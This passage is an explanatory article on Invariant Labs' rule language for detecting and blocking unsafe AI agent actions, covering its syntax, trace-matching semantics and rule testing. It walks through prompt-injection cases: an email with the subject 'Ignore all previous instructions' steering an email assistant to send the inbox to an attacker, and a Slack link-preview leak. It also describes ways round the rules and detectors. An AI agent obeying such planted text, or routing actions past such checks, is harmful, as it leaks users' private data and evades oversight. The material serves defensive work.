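# Invariant Labs' guardrail language for AI agents: how it works, how to use it and how it was received

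## What the language is for and where it came from

The Invariant language is a small rule language for detecting unsafe behaviour by AI agents, programs in which a language model takes actions as well as writing text. A developer writes a rule describing something the agent must not do, such as emailing a stranger after reading private mail. A checker compares the record of the agent's steps with the rule and reports or blocks any match. Invariant Labs, a company in Zurich, published the language in 2024 and rereleased it in April 2025 under the name Guardrails. The security company Snyk bought Invariant Labs two months later.

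### An email assistant and its trace

Invariant Labs' *What we've learned from analyzing hundreds of AI web agent traces* (2024) defines an agent as a system that combines reasoning with tool use to carry out a user's task. A tool is an ordinary software function, such as a web search or a calendar lookup. To use one, the model writes a request with the tool's name and arguments. The surrounding program runs the function and returns the result to the model, which then decides what to do next.

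Invariant Labs' *Securing Agents with Rules* sets out the standard example in the company's documentation, an email assistant with two tools. `get_inbox` fetches the user's emails, and `send_email` sends a message, given a recipient, a subject and a body. If the user asks the assistant to reply to Peter, the assistant first requests `get_inbox`. This request is a tool call, and the emails that come back are the tool output. One is from Peter, asking whether the user is free tomorrow. The assistant then makes a second tool call, to `send_email`, with Peter as the recipient.

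A trace is the record of such a run. *AI Agents with Formal Security Guarantees* (Balunović, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced the language, defines a trace as a sequence of four kinds of events: user messages, agent messages, tool calls and tool outputs. The trace is stored on disk as a list in JSON, a common text format for structured data, and Invariant Labs' *Advanced Guardrails* describes the layout. Each tool call has an identifier, a tool name and arguments. Each tool output can include the identifier of the call that produced it, so a program reading the trace can match each result to its request.

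In the version of the example on Invariant Labs' project page, the inbox also contains a second email, from a sender called "Attacker", with the subject line "Ignore all previous instructions". The model receives this email as text, along with the user's request and Peter's note, and cannot reliably tell an instruction from a piece of mail. If it obeys the email, its next tool call sends the attacker an email with the subject "User Inbox". In this kind of attack, called prompt injection, someone plants text in material that an agent reads so that the agent will follow their instructions. The attacker needs only the user's email address, not access to their account.

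Many agents now get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to external tool servers. Instead of writing `get_inbox`, the developer of the email assistant can connect it to an MCP server that already offers that tool. This saves work, but the assistant may then depend on tools that someone else wrote and maintains. Anthropic introduced MCP in November 2024, after the first release of the Invariant language, so the protocol is missing from the early documents but prominent in the later ones.

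### Why checking single messages is not enough

A filter that looks at one message at a time has little evidence of a problem here, because reading the inbox and sending email are both part of the assistant's job. The harm comes from reading the inbox and then emailing someone who should not see what was in it. *Contextual guardrails for agentic AI* (2025), an article on the relaunched product, makes the same point about an agent that reads a spreadsheet and then posts a link in the chat service Slack.

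That Slack case comes from Balunović and colleagues, who used it to motivate the language. Their agent has to read a spreadsheet of customer feedback and send its owner a Slack message summarising the five most negative comments. Only the owner receives the message, so the whole run looks internal. By default, however, Slack opens every link in such a message to build a preview. An attacker can therefore use the feedback form to request that the summary include a link with the spreadsheet's contents encoded in the web address. When Slack opens the link, the attacker's server logs the address, including those contents. The researchers tried this on two widely used agent systems and recovered the spreadsheet's contents from their own server logs. Both providers fixed the problem after the researchers reported it.

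Balunović and colleagues tested whether a filter could catch the planted text instead. They ran ProtectAI's prompt injection detector on five rows of customer feedback. It flagged a harmless comment that mentioned a token, with a score of 0.99, and labelled the row with the real injection as safe. A test of one detector on five rows is too small to establish an error rate, but it does show that a usable attack can get past a detector of this kind, and an attacker can keep rewording until one does.

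The paper proposes constraining the agent's actions instead of judging the wording of the text it reads. Whatever the spreadsheet contains, the agent may not read it and then send a Slack message with link previews on. Rephrasing the attack does not get around this rule, because the rule does not depend on wording. However, it also blocks those actions when nobody has planted anything and the owner only wants a summary. In this case the agent can easily send the same message with previews off, but other rules interfere more with legitimate use.

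### A first rule

The rule below is for the email assistant. It follows the opening example in the November 2024 version of Invariant Labs' project page, *Invariant Analyzer for AI Agent Traces*, with the variables renamed for clarity.

```
raise "only Peter may get email once the inbox is open" if:
    (inbox_call: ToolCall) -> (email_call: ToolCall)
    inbox_call is tool:get_inbox
    email_call is tool:send_email({
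        to: "^(?!Peter$).*$"
    })
```

This rule reports a violation if the agent has called `get_inbox` and later calls `send_email` with a recipient other than Peter. The text in quotation marks on the first line is the error message. The second line names two tool calls and uses the arrow, called the flow operator, to require that one comes before the other. The lines after it state which tools the two calls must involve. The string after `to:` is a regular expression, a standard notation for patterns in text, that matches any recipient except exactly "Peter". The rule fires only if all of these conditions are met together. The next section explains exactly what that means and how the checker searches a trace.

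Rules in this language describe what is forbidden. Whatever no rule describes, the checker lets through. (Readers who look the language up may meet a sample in *Contextual guardrails for agentic AI* that opens with the word `deny`. That sample is not in the Invariant language, where a rule opens with `raise`.)

The rule fires at the call to `send_email` on the trace with the attacker's email, and does not fire on the trace where the assistant answers Peter. But it would also fire if the user asked the assistant to check the inbox and then write to a colleague, because it doesn't check what the email contains or whether anyone planted anything. A developer can loosen the rule. Another rule on the same project page permits any address within the user's own organisation. Invariant Labs also offers a version for the same assistant that blocks the outgoing email only if a detector, a built-in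 function that inspects content, has found a prompt injection in the inbox. That version lets most harmless emails through, but it brings back the weakness that Balunović and colleagues had complained of, since an injection that the detector misses also gets past the rule.

### Invariant Labs and the 2024 Analyzer

Fischer (2024), in *ETH Spin-Off*, announced on 12 August 2024 that the company had become an official spin-off of ETH Zurich, the Swiss technical university, building on the founding team's research there. According to Parsers VC's *Invariant Labs*, an entry in a start-up database, the computer science professors Martin Vechev and Florian Tramèr founded the company in 2024 with three of their graduates.

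Sources differ on who was chief technology officer. Invariant Labs' team page lists Luca Beurer-Kellner in that post, with Marc Fischer as chief executive and the two professors as advisors. The SRI Lab, a research group at ETH Zurich, lists Mislav Balunović as co-founder and chief technology officer. The post may have changed hands. Fischer, Beurer-Kellner and Balunović are probably the three graduates, and they wrote the 2024 paper with Vechev. The team's earlier projects include LMQL, a programming language for querying language models.

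Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates the checker's code repository to 8 May 2024. The paper followed in July, at a workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in Vienna. It proposed placing a "security analyzer" next to the agent. Before each tool call, the analyzer checks the trace so far against a set of rules, called a policy, and raises an error if the proposed action would break one of them. The word "formal" in the title refers to this check. When the analyzer passes an action, it guarantees only that no rule in the policy matches.

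The paper's evidence consists of short case studies. Besides the Slack leak, they cover a coding agent that uploads a secret key to GitHub, an agent that runs risky code after visiting an outside website, and one that sends email after opening a document with personal data. Each case study includes a rule that forbids the behaviour. The paper does not measure how often such rules would interrupt an agent doing ordinary work.

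Invariant Labs presented the paper in a blog post, *Agents with Formal Security Guarantees* (25 July 2024), together with the Analyzer, the open-source program that implemented it. The company at first called the Analyzer a "security scanner" and said it could be used to search recorded traces for violations and to monitor an agent while it runs.

### From debugging back to security

By the end of November 2024, Invariant Labs had shifted the Analyzer's emphasis from security to debugging. The one-line description on the project page no longer included the word "security" and called the Analyzer a "trace scanner" for finding "bugs and quirks". Debugging came first in the page's list of uses, and the first worked example was about a coding agent that gets stuck scrolling through long files. To find such runs, the developer filters a collection of traces with a pattern of three `scroll_down`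 calls, each before the next. The pattern uses the same arrow and tool conditions as a security rule. The shift to debugging was a small step for the language because a repeated action and a data leak are both sequences of events in a trace.

On 10 July 2024, before the company announced its paper, Balunović had already written up an analysis of hundreds of traces from a web-browsing agent. In one trace, the agent typed the same search into a map website about twenty times because the text box added each new query to the old one instead of replacing it. After repairs like fixing this problem and a switch to a newer model, the agent's success rate on the map tasks rose from 30% to 46%. Both changes were made together, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the repairs.

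On 17 December 2024 the company released two more tools, which Petrache and Beurer-Kellner described in Invariant Labs' *Releasing Explorer & Testing* (2024). Explorer displays traces in a browser, so developers do not have to read raw JSON. Testing is a library for writing automated tests of an agent's behaviour. On the same day the index at Ecosyste.ms recorded a new summary for the repository that mentioned "debuggable unit testing" but not security. For a while the company marketed its tools as a toolkit, and Invariant Labs' *Invariant Agent Stack*, a page for the downloadable package, lists the Analyzer third, after Testing and Explorer.

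Security became the main focus again with Invariant Guardrails, whose release *Contextual guardrails for agentic AI* dates to 17 April 2025. Invariant Labs announced it as a system "for MCP and agentic AI applications". The rules kept their form, including `raise`, the arrow and the tool conditions. The larger change was that checking could move out of the agent's own program. With the 2024 Analyzer, developers who wanted live protection had to insert a monitor into that program and call it before and after each use of a tool. Guardrails came with Gateway, a proxy that sits between the agent and its model or tool servers and applies the rules to the traffic. The developer changes the address to which the agent sends its requests and can leave the rest of the agent's code unchanged.

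Explorer remained and also became the place to configure and test rules. In June, SiliconANGLE's *Snyk acquires Invariant Labs to expand AI agent security capabilities* (2025) listed a fourth product, mcp-scan, alongside Explorer, Gateway and Guardrails. It inspects MCP servers for known kinds of attack.

### Rego, Datalog and Python

Invariant Labs has given several accounts of where the language came from, and these mention Rego and Datalog. Rego is the query language of Open Policy Agent (OPA), a general-purpose engine that organisations use to check requests and system settings against written policies. Datalog is a declarative logic language for querying deductive databases, which can infer new facts from the ones they store.

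Rego's designers took inspiration from Datalog and, according to Open Policy Agent's *Policy Language*, extended it to structured documents such as JSON. An agent's trace is a JSON document, so Rego was a natural model for a language about traces.

Accounts of the language differ depending on where and when they were published. Beurer-Kellner gave one in *Show HN*, a post presenting Guardrails on the technology forum Hacker News around 18 April 2025, under the username lbeurerkellner. The most recent is on the current package page, Invariant Labs' *Invariant Guardrails*.

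| Where | When | Stated origin |
|---|---|---|
| Workshop paper, Balunović and colleagues | July 2024 | Syntax "based on Python" |
| Blog post, Invariant Labs | 25 July 2024 | Open Policy Agent |
| Project page, Invariant Labs | November 2024 | Rego, Datalog and Python |
| Hacker News post, lbeurerkellner | April 2025 | "Python-inspired" language; the idea goes back to OPA/Rego |
| Package page, Invariant Labs | Version 0.3.5 | "Python-inspired" rules |

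The 2025 descriptions of the language no longer mention Datalog, and the package page also omits Rego. These omissions don't indicate a redesign, since the July 2024 blog post had already left out Datalog and the rule for the email assistant has the same structure in 2024 and 2025. The descriptions seem to have been shortened to suit their audience, as far more developers know Python than have heard of Datalog. On Hacker News, Beurer-Kellner mistakenly called OPA and Rego policy languages for authentication, which means establishing who a user is. They are usually used for authorization, deciding what a user may do, which is also closer to what an Invariant rule does for an agent.

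The language's syntax resembles Python's, but its rules are evaluated differently, so the Python label can mislead learners. Imports, function calls and tests such as `"fight club" in msg.content` look and behave as a Python programmer would expect. But a Python program runs its lines in order, while the lines of a rule are conditions, and the checker looks for events in the trace that satisfy all of them at once. This approach comes from Datalog and Rego.

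## How a rule is checked against a trace

The lines of a rule determine which events the checker considers and what it tests about them.

### The parts of a rule

The rule below stops the email assistant from emailing anyone outside the company after it has read an email containing an access key or a similar secret. It combines constructions from the project page and Invariant Labs' *Reference for Rule Writing*, and uses an invented company address.

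```
from invariant.detectors import secrets

is_outside_email(call: ToolCall) :=
    call is tool:send_email({ to: "^(?!.*@acme.com$).*$" })

raise "no outside email after reading a secret" if:
    (inbox: ToolOutput) -> (email: ToolCall)
    inbox is tool:get_inbox
    found := secrets(inbox.content)
    len(found) > 0
    is_outside_email(email)
```

After `raise`, a rule's author can write an error object instead of a plain message. The object carries part of the match, as in `PolicyViolation("...", call=email)`, and the program around the agent can use it to identify which email to hold back.

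`(inbox: ToolOutput)` and `(email: ToolCall)` declare typed variables. Invariant Labs explains on the package page that the checker assigns each checkable message to such a variable in turn and runs ordinary lines "like regular Python" on the current value. The type limits which messages the checker tries, so it never assigns a user message to `email`.

A rule fires only when all its lines hold, so an extra line can only make it fire less often. This removes false alarms but may add misses. A single line can also contain `or` and `not`.

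The expression `is tool:` tests the tool's name, and the braces after it can hold patterns for the arguments. The patterns listed on Invariant Labs' project page include exact text, regular expressions, lists and the wildcard `*`. Labels such as `<EMAIL_ADDRESS>` run a detector on the argument. According to the list, a regular expression has an `r` before the quotation marks, and text without it must match exactly. But the rule about Peter on the same page has no `r`, and the printed result shows its expression working as a pattern, so plain text seems to work as a regular expression too. A dot in a regular expression stands for any character, so `alice@mail.com` would then also match `alice@mailxcom`.

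Outside a rule, `:=` after a name with a parameter in parentheses defines a predicate, here `is_outside_email`, that several rules can share. Inside a rule, `:=` names a value that the checker computes from an event it has already chosen. Naming `found` doesn't enlarge the search, because each choice of `inbox` gives one value of `found`.

The first line imports a Python function. Balunović and colleagues allow any Python function as a condition, which is how rules use detectors. The function can be a short pattern test, a trained classifier or a request to another language model. The rule looks the same in each case, but the reliability differs greatly.

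### What a variable can stand for

Invariant Labs' *Agents and Traces* lists three types of event that a variable can range over: `Message`, `ToolCall` and `ToolOutput`. The `role` field of a `Message` records whether it came from the user, the assistant or the system.

The checker treats each tool call as a separate event, although the JSON file usually nests the call inside one of the assistant's messages. A trace can therefore have more events than the file has entries. Invariant Labs' *Invariant Security Analyzer*, the July 2024 version of the project page, demonstrates this with a command that prints a trace as the checker reads it. The sample file has three messages, and the last contains a call to a tool named `retriever`. The printout has four events: the three messages and then the call.

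The types may also overlap. In the 2025 data model, `ToolOutput` is a subtype of `Message`, so under Python's usual rules `(msg: Message)` would also match tool outputs. But a comment beside that variable in Invariant Labs' example lists only user, system and assistant messages. Outside text reaches an agent mainly through tool outputs, so a developer searching all messages for planted instructions should test whether `(msg: Message)` matches tool outputs or write a separate rule for `ToolOutput`.

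A variable can range over the parts of an event too. One rule on the project page covers an email tool that sends several messages in one call:

```
(outgoing_mail: dict) in call2.function.arguments.emails
outgoing_mail.to != sender
```

The checker assigns each item in the `emails` list to `outgoing_mail` in turn, and the rule fires if any of them goes to someone other than `sender`. Another rule on that page checks whether the current user may see each document chunk that a search tool returned. The user's name comes from outside the trace, as `input.username`, so the same trace can break the policy for Alice, an ordinary user, and comply with it for Bob, an administrator.

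### The definition in the 2024 paper

Balunović and colleagues write a trace as a sequence t = (t₁, …, tₙ) and a rule as a pair (V, C), where V is a set of variables and C a set of conditions. An assignment f gives each variable v in V some event f(v) = tⱼ from the trace. The rule applies if at least one assignment makes every condition true:

there is an f such that c(f(v₁), …, f(vₖ)) = 1 for every c in C.

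In the rule about secrets, V contains `inbox` and `email`. C contains the arrow, the two tool tests and the test for secrets. C also contains the variables' types, since they limit which events each variable can take.

The checker goes through the policy and, for each rule that applies, adds the rule's message to a list of errors. If the list is empty, the trace passes. Under this definition, a rule applies if at least one assignment matches, and it adds only one error no matter how many match.

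The released checker returns the location of a match along with the message. In one example on the project page, a web search returns "Paris is the capital of France." and a rule forbids results containing "France". The error includes the location `3.content:24-30`, which means entry 3 of the trace, counting from zero, and the characters from position 24 up to position 30 of its content. To report a location, the checker has to keep track of which events matched. Every rule in that example matches only once, so the example doesn't show whether several matches would produce several errors.

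The definition allows two variables to match the same event. For example, a rule meant to catch an agent sending two emails might declare two `ToolCall` variables, each with the condition `is tool:send_email`, but a single email would satisfy both. The rule needs an arrow between the variables to require two different events.

### Earlier and immediately earlier

Balunović and colleagues define the arrow a -> b as true if a trace t has positions i < j with tᵢ = a and tⱼ = b. Any number of events can lie between them. *Dataflow Rules*, in Invariant Labs' 2025 documentation, gives the arrow the same meaning and calls such flows "any-distance". To put three events in order, a rule writer uses two lines, a -> b and b -> c.

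The 2024 project page describes the arrow as requiring "two consecutive tool calls in the trace". This contradicts the paper if "consecutive" means that no other tool call comes between them. Suppose the assistant reads the inbox, looks something up in the calendar and then emails the attacker. The rule about Peter would catch this under the paper's definition but miss it under that reading of the project page. The page's example fits both definitions because its trace has only two tool calls. The later documentation matches the paper, so "consecutive" was most likely imprecise.

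The 2025 documentation adds a second operator, ~>, for immediate succession. Invariant Labs uses it to match a tool call with the output that directly follows:

```
(call: ToolCall) ~> (output: ToolOutput)
```

This works when the agent makes one call at a time. If one message contains two calls and both outputs come afterwards, the second call lies between the first call and its output. The documentation requires that there be "no other message in between" but does not explain whether a tool call counts as a message. A rule author who wants to select the output of a particular tool can avoid the problem by writing `output is tool:get_inbox`, which needs no second variable.

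The name "flow operator" comes from information flow analysis, which checks whether private data in a program can reach an untrusted destination. In ordinary software, an analyser can follow a value from one variable to the next. It cannot do this inside a language model, which reads the whole conversation and may use any part of it in its next action. The arrow therefore checks only the order of events and treats everything the agent saw earlier as a possible influence on what it does later.

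Matching by order can catch leaks that a search for the original text would miss. In the Slack attack, the agent encoded the spreadsheet's contents before putting them in a link, but the arrow still matches because the agent read the spreadsheet first. However, the arrow also matches when the later action has nothing to do with the earlier one.

### Checking a five-event trace by hand

The quick-start example on the project page has a trace of five events.

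| Event | Type | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `Message` | User: "Reply to Peter's message" |
| 2 | `Message` | Assistant: no text |
| 3 | `ToolCall` | `get_inbox` |
| 4 | `ToolOutput` | One email from Peter, one from the attacker |
| 5 | `ToolCall` | `send_email`, addressed to "Attacker" |

The first rule in the previous section has two variables, `inbox_call` and `email_call`, both of type `ToolCall`. Only events 3 and 5 have that type, so there are 2 × 2 = 4 assignments to try. Without the types there would be 5 × 5 = 25.

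| `inbox_call` | `email_call` | In order? | `inbox_call` is `get_inbox`? | `email_call` is an email to someone other than Peter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | No | Yes | No |
| 3 | 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 3 | No | No | No |
| 5 | 5 | No | No | Yes |

Assigning event 3 to `inbox_call` and event 5 to `email_call` satisfies every condition, so the rule fires. If the email in event 5 had gone to Peter, both "yes" entries in the last column would be "no", and the trace would pass.

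An author could also write this rule with `(inbox: ToolOutput)` in place of the first tool call. Only event 4 has that type, which leaves two assignments, and the rule again fires on event 5. The two versions can give different results if the agent requests `get_inbox` and `send_email` in the same message. The agent wrote that email before it saw the inbox, so the inbox cannot have influenced the email. The version with `ToolOutput` does not fire, but the version with two tool calls does if the checker keeps the calls in the order the message lists them.

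### Counting repetitions

A rule can find three repeated calls by using three variables joined by two arrows. Invariant Labs' *Loop Detection* gives such a rule for a tool called `check_status`. The three calls in its sample trace are identical, including their identifiers, so the checker has to distinguish them by position. If it compared only their content, two identical calls would match a rule meant for three.

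Longer loops would need many more variables. The `count` construction avoids this, as in this rule adapted from the same page:

```
from invariant import count

raise "three or more machines requested" if:
    count(min=3):
        (request: ToolCall)
        request is tool:allocate_virtual_machine
```

The block under `count` has its own variable. The condition holds if the number of different assignments that satisfy the block is at least `min` and, if the rule sets a `max`, at most `max`. In the sample trace, the agent requests one virtual machine and then two more in a single message. That makes three assignments, so the rule fires.

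The upper limit is less useful than it looks. Another example from Invariant Labs, here with a new message and new variable names, combines `count` with a variable outside the block:

```
raise "agent keeps checking the status" if:
    (start: ToolCall)
    start is tool:check_status
    count(min=2, max=10):
        start -> (later: ToolCall)
        later is tool:check_status
```

Under the definition of `count`, the rule fires on any trace with three or more calls to `check_status`. This is because `start` can be any of these calls, and the third from last has exactly two after it, which satisfies the block. The accompanying text instead states that the rule does not fire if there are more than ten calls. With twelve calls, for example, eleven come after the first, which is too many, but ten come after the second, so the rule fires when `start` is the second call.

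The upper limit would work if something tied `start` to the first call in the trace. Even then, the cutoff would be eleven calls in total, because the block does not count `start` itself. The limit matters even less in live use, because a checker that checks the trace after every step raises the error at the third call, before there can be a twelfth.

### The cost of trying every combination

According to Balunović and colleagues, the analyzer fills in a rule such as the one about Peter "with all possible pairs of tool calls". With n tool calls and k variables there are nᵏ assignments. If arrows put all the variables in one order, only n! / (k!(n − k)!) of these can pass. A trace with 40 tool calls gives these figures:

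| Variables | All assignments | Assignments in order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 1,600 | 780 |
| 3 | 64,000 | 9,880 |
| 4 | 2,560,000 | 91,390 |

Most practical rules have one or two variables, and a computer can compare a few thousand tool names quickly. A checker can also reduce the work by testing each variable alone before forming pairs. If 3 of the 40 calls are to `get_inbox` and 5 are to `send_email`, only 15 pairs remain.

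Live monitoring also repeats work, because the checker runs again at every step. If it started afresh each time, it would examine 10,660 ordered pairs in all by the fortieth call. If it stored earlier results, it would only need to examine the new pairs at each step. The fortieth call adds the 39 pairs that end with it, which brings the total for the run to 780. The November 2024 checker has an interface suited to this approach, because its command `monitor.check(past_events, pending_events)` separates what has already happened from what the agent is about to do.

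Invariant Labs' *Guardrails in Gateway* describes the 2025 engine as "stateful, cached, and pre-computed". While the model is generating its response, the engine evaluates every part of a rule that depends only on earlier events, so little remains to check when the response arrives. Models often take seconds to respond, so this should reduce the delay. But the description gives no algorithm or timings, so a developer with long traces has to measure the delay.

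Detectors are a bigger concern than the number of pairs. For example, a rule might use a classifier to look for a prompt injection in any tool output, and forbid any tool call after one is found. With 40 outputs and 40 calls, a naive checker might run the classifier once for each pair, or 1,600 times, which would take 160 seconds at a tenth of a second per run. If the checker stores the result for each output, it needs only 40 runs, or four seconds. The caching that Invariant Labs describes matters most for rules of this kind.

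Rego policies involve the same kind of search. Open Policy Agent's *Policy Performance* explains that the engine generally has to try all possible values of the variables, but can sometimes do less. If a rule can produce only one fixed result, the engine stops at the first match. It also builds an index that rules out many rules before evaluating them, and the guide lists which conditions the index can use. A profiler measures where the time goes. A Rego author can therefore work out in advance whether a policy will be fast, which Invariant Labs' description does not make possible.

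### When a field is missing

Some events lack fields that a rule refers to. In Invariant Labs' data model, a message's `content` is optional, and an assistant message that only calls a tool often has none. The documentation does not specify how the checker evaluates a condition such as `"send" in msg.content` when `content` is missing.

In Python, searching for text in `None`, the empty value, causes an error. The checker could pass this error on, which might interrupt the agent needlessly, or it could treat the condition as false, so that the rule does not match. In July 2024, the assistant message in Invariant Labs' quick-start example had the content `None`. By November the content was an empty string, which avoids the problem because a text search on an empty string finds nothing.

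In Rego, the documented default is that a built-in function given the wrong kind of value returns "undefined" and the rule does not hold. Open Policy Agent also has a strict mode that reports the error. The default is safe for a rule that grants access, because an undefined result means the user gets no access. But if a rule describes forbidden behaviour, as every Invariant rule does, treating a missing field as "no match" lets the action through. A developer can test how a given version of Invariant behaves by checking one message without content.

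### What the language shares with Datalog

The rule about the inbox could look like this in Datalog:

```
leak(X, Y) :-
    call(X, get_inbox), call(Y, send_email), before(X, Y).
```

The part after `:-` is the body, and its commas mean "and". For every X and Y that satisfy the body, the program adds `leak(X, Y)` to its facts. An Invariant rule has the same kind of body, but a match produces an error instead of a new fact.

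| Feature | Datalog | Invariant language |
|---|---|---|
| All conditions in the body must hold | Yes | Yes |
| What variables stand for | Values in stored facts | Events, or items inside events |
| Named, reusable conditions | Derived relations | Predicates defined with `:=` |
| Recursion | Yes | None in the published examples |
| Conclusions that other rules can use | Yes, as new facts | None in the published examples |
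| Counting | In extended versions | `count` |
| Arbitrary functions and model calls | Not in the core language | Yes |

The shared features make each rule easy to read on its own. An author can add a rule to a policy without working out how it interacts with the others, because no rule can cancel another's error. The author also doesn't have to write any search code. But the amount of searching is hidden, and adding a third variable can multiply it by 40 without making the rule look much more complicated.

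Recursion lets a Datalog rule refer to itself. If an agent copies a private file to a second file, the second to a third, and so on, and then uploads the last one, two short Datalog rules can mark the first file and every later copy as private, however long the chain is. The published Invariant examples have no equivalent. An author could write one rule for each length of chain, or forbid every upload after the agent has read the private file, which is simpler but also blocks uploads of unrelated files. But without recursion, the number of assignments for a rule depends only on its variables and the trace, and nobody has to reason about rules that depend on each other.

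A match produces only an error, so a rule cannot record for later use that an agent has seen private data. Every rule that depends on this fact has to look for the private data again. A named predicate lets the rule's author write the condition once, but it stores nothing in the trace.

Rules about something that did not happen are also difficult to write. For example, a company might want to forbid a payment unless someone has approved it earlier in the trace. In the paper's definition, conditions apply to events that exist, and `not` reverses a test on those events, so it cannot by itself express that there is no approval anywhere. Extended versions of Datalog can express this by negating a derived relation. In the Invariant language, `count` with a maximum of zero would in principle have the same meaning, but every `count` in Invariant Labs' rule reference has a minimum of two or three.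 The other way is to pass the relevant part of the trace to a custom Python function that searches it.

Python functions extend the language well beyond Datalog. For example, one rule on the project page uses a function that parses the code an agent is about to run and lists the modules it imports. The rule fires if the agent has visited an outside web page and the code then imports `os`, the module that gives access to the operating system. In plain Datalog, a separate program would first have to turn the code into facts.

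This freedom removes two guarantees of core Datalog, which always finishes and always gives the same answer over a finite set of facts. A Python function can run forever, crash or depend on a remote service. A language model may answer differently when given the same text twice. So whether a trace passes can depend on when the developer checks it.

Like Datalog, Rego derives values that other rules can use, and like the Invariant language, it works on JSON. Several sample policies from Open Policy Agent define when to allow a request, and one begins with `default allow := false`, which refuses any request that no rule allows. The Invariant language has only `raise`, so a developer who wants to permit only five tools has to write a rule that matches any other tool.

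### What the formal guarantee covers

Balunović and colleagues give a "formal guarantee" that no rule matches an action that passes the check, and under their definition this is correct. A trace has finitely many events and a rule has finitely many variables, so the checker can try every assignment of events to variables. If they all fail, the rule does not apply. For the five-event trace with the email readdressed to Peter, the table of four failed assignments proves that the rule does not apply.

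They also make the stronger claim that the agent will not perform a dangerous sequence of actions, whatever data it retrieves. This can also be true, and it is the more valuable property. The trace contains no forbidden pattern at the start of a run. Before each tool call, the checker adds the proposed call to the trace and blocks it if a forbidden pattern appears. The calls the agent carries out therefore never complete a forbidden pattern, however an attacker words the planted text.

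The argument holds only for patterns that end in a tool call, because a tool's output reaches the checker after the tool has run. If a rule fires because a search result contains personal data, the program can keep that result from the model or the user, but it cannot undo the search. The argument also holds only if every action passes through the checker. If the agent sends ten emails using a tool that runs Python code, the trace contains one call to that tool and no call to `send_email`, so the rule about Peter does not fire.

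The guarantee is also only as reliable as the rule's conditions. The checker evaluates `call is tool:send_email` by comparing a name, which leaves little room for error. But a clean result from `prompt_injection(inbox.content)` means only that the classifier did not report an injection. Invariant Labs warns that classifier-based detection is "only a heuristic" and recommends adding rules on data flow and tool use. A policy can contain both kinds of condition, and the checker returns the same empty list of errors for either kind.

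Even exact conditions can express the wrong policy. One of the case studies by Balunović and colleagues concerns an agent that reads a document with personal data. Their text states that the agent may not send an email afterwards unless the recipient owns the document. The last line of the printed rule is:

```
output.owner == call.recipient
```

This condition is true when the recipient owns the document, so the rule as printed would block the permitted email and allow the leak to a stranger. It should use `!=` instead of `==`. Another rule in the paper is meant to stop an agent from running risky code after visiting an untrusted website, but its pattern matches addresses that begin with `trusted.com`. These are probably slips in examples prepared for print, but a checker would have enforced both rules exactly as written, and its guarantee would have been formally correct.

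The paper's comparison with ordinary software also needs some care. Program analysis, the field the paper draws on, often proves something about every possible run of a program before anyone starts it. The Analyzer examines one run at a time, either as it happens or from a recording, and never examines the agent's program or its model. Invariant Labs called it a "static analyzer" on the package page for the Agent Stack, which is misleading because static analysis normally means examining a program without running it. A clean recording provides no evidence that the next run will be clean. To protect the next run, the checker has to be present during it and able to block.

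The definition also assumes a single sequence of events. Balunović and colleagues acknowledge that flows with several agents can branch and loop, but leave the details of handling these to future work. In 2025, Invariant Labs still defined a trace as a sequence.

Suppose one agent reads the inbox and saves a summary in a shared file, and a second agent opens the file and emails its contents to a stranger. If each agent has its own trace, neither trace contains both the reading and the sending, so the rule about Peter misses the leak. If the developer merged the two traces into one list ordered by time, the rule would catch this leak, but it would also fire whenever the second agent sent an unrelated email after the first had opened the inbox. To distinguish these cases, the checker would need a record of which information passed from one agent to the other, which the order of events does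 not provide.

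## Writing a rule and avoiding the common mistakes

The checker enforces a rule as written, including any mistakes, so whoever writes the rule has to decide what to forbid and then test whether the pattern describes it. Several of Invariant Labs' published examples fail this test.

### From a list of tools to a tested rule

Invariant Labs advises developers to start with what the agent can do: its tools, the parameters they take, and whether they give access to private data, send email, delete files or make payments. For the email assistant, extended here with a web search and two calendar tools, the list could look like this:

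| Tool | Returns text that outsiders can write | Returns private data | Sends something out |
|---|---|---|---|
| `get_inbox` | Yes | Yes | No |
| `read_calendar` | Yes, in invitations | Yes | No |
| `search_web` | Yes | No | Yes, the query |
| `create_event` | No | No | Yes, to the guests |
| `send_email` | No | No | Yes |

A web search sends data out, which is easy to overlook. In one trace on Invariant Labs' project page, the agent searches for "bob@mail.com want's to know about Paris", which gives the user's email address to the search provider.

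The next step is to pair the tools that return private or untrusted text with the tools that send something out, and to decide which combinations the agent can do without. Here there are three of each, so nine pairs. A single rule can cover several pairs by comparing tool names with lists:

```
raise "no email or invitations after reading private data" if:
    (source: ToolCall) -> (action: ToolCall)
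    source.function.name in ["get_inbox", "read_calendar"]
    action.function.name in ["send_email", "create_event"]
```

This covers four pairs, but it also stops the assistant from answering any email. Most authors would narrow it to recipients outside the company.

The author then tries the rule on at least one trace that should trigger it and one that should not. The package for version 0.3.5 has a class called `LocalPolicy` that runs the check on the developer's own machine:

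```
from invariant.analyzer import LocalPolicy

policy = LocalPolicy.from_string("""
raise "no outside email after reading the inbox" if:
    (source: ToolCall) -> (email: ToolCall)
    source is tool:get_inbox
    email is tool:send_email
    not match("^[a-z0-9._+-]+@ourcompany[.]com$",
              email.function.arguments.to.lower())
""")

def step(id, name, arguments):
    return {"role": "assistant", "content": "", "tool_calls": [
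        {"id": id, "type": "function",
         "function": {"name": name, "arguments": arguments}}]}

def trace(recipient):
    return [
        step("1", "get_inbox", {}),
        {"role": "tool", "tool_call_id": "1", "content": "Are you free?"},
        step("2", "send_email", {"to": recipient}),
    ]

assert policy.analyze(trace("eve@attacker.com")).errors
assert not policy.analyze(trace("peter@ourcompany.com")).errors
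```

The last two lines stop the program if the rule doesn't flag Eve's address or if it flags Peter's. You can test another address by adding one line.

The tests should include cases close to the boundary, because two easy traces prove little. *ActPlane* (2026), a paper on enforcing rules for agents in the operating system, describes a test of 38 rules on five traces each. Three traces break the rule, and the other two comply but either come close to the boundary or resemble a violation. The researchers also had a separate AI agent translate each rule into a policy without seeing the traces, so that the agent could not fit the policy to the test. A developer can get a similar benefit by asking a colleague to choose the test addresses.

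A rule that passes these tests can still get in the way of real work. In Invariant Labs' Explorer, each rule can be set to `Block`, which rejects the request, `Log`, which lets it pass but marks the violation in the trace, or `Paused`, which skips the rule. Running a new rule on `Log` for a week or two reveals its false alarms without interrupting anyone, but not the harmful runs it failed to match, because nothing marks them.

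### Matching a tool's arguments

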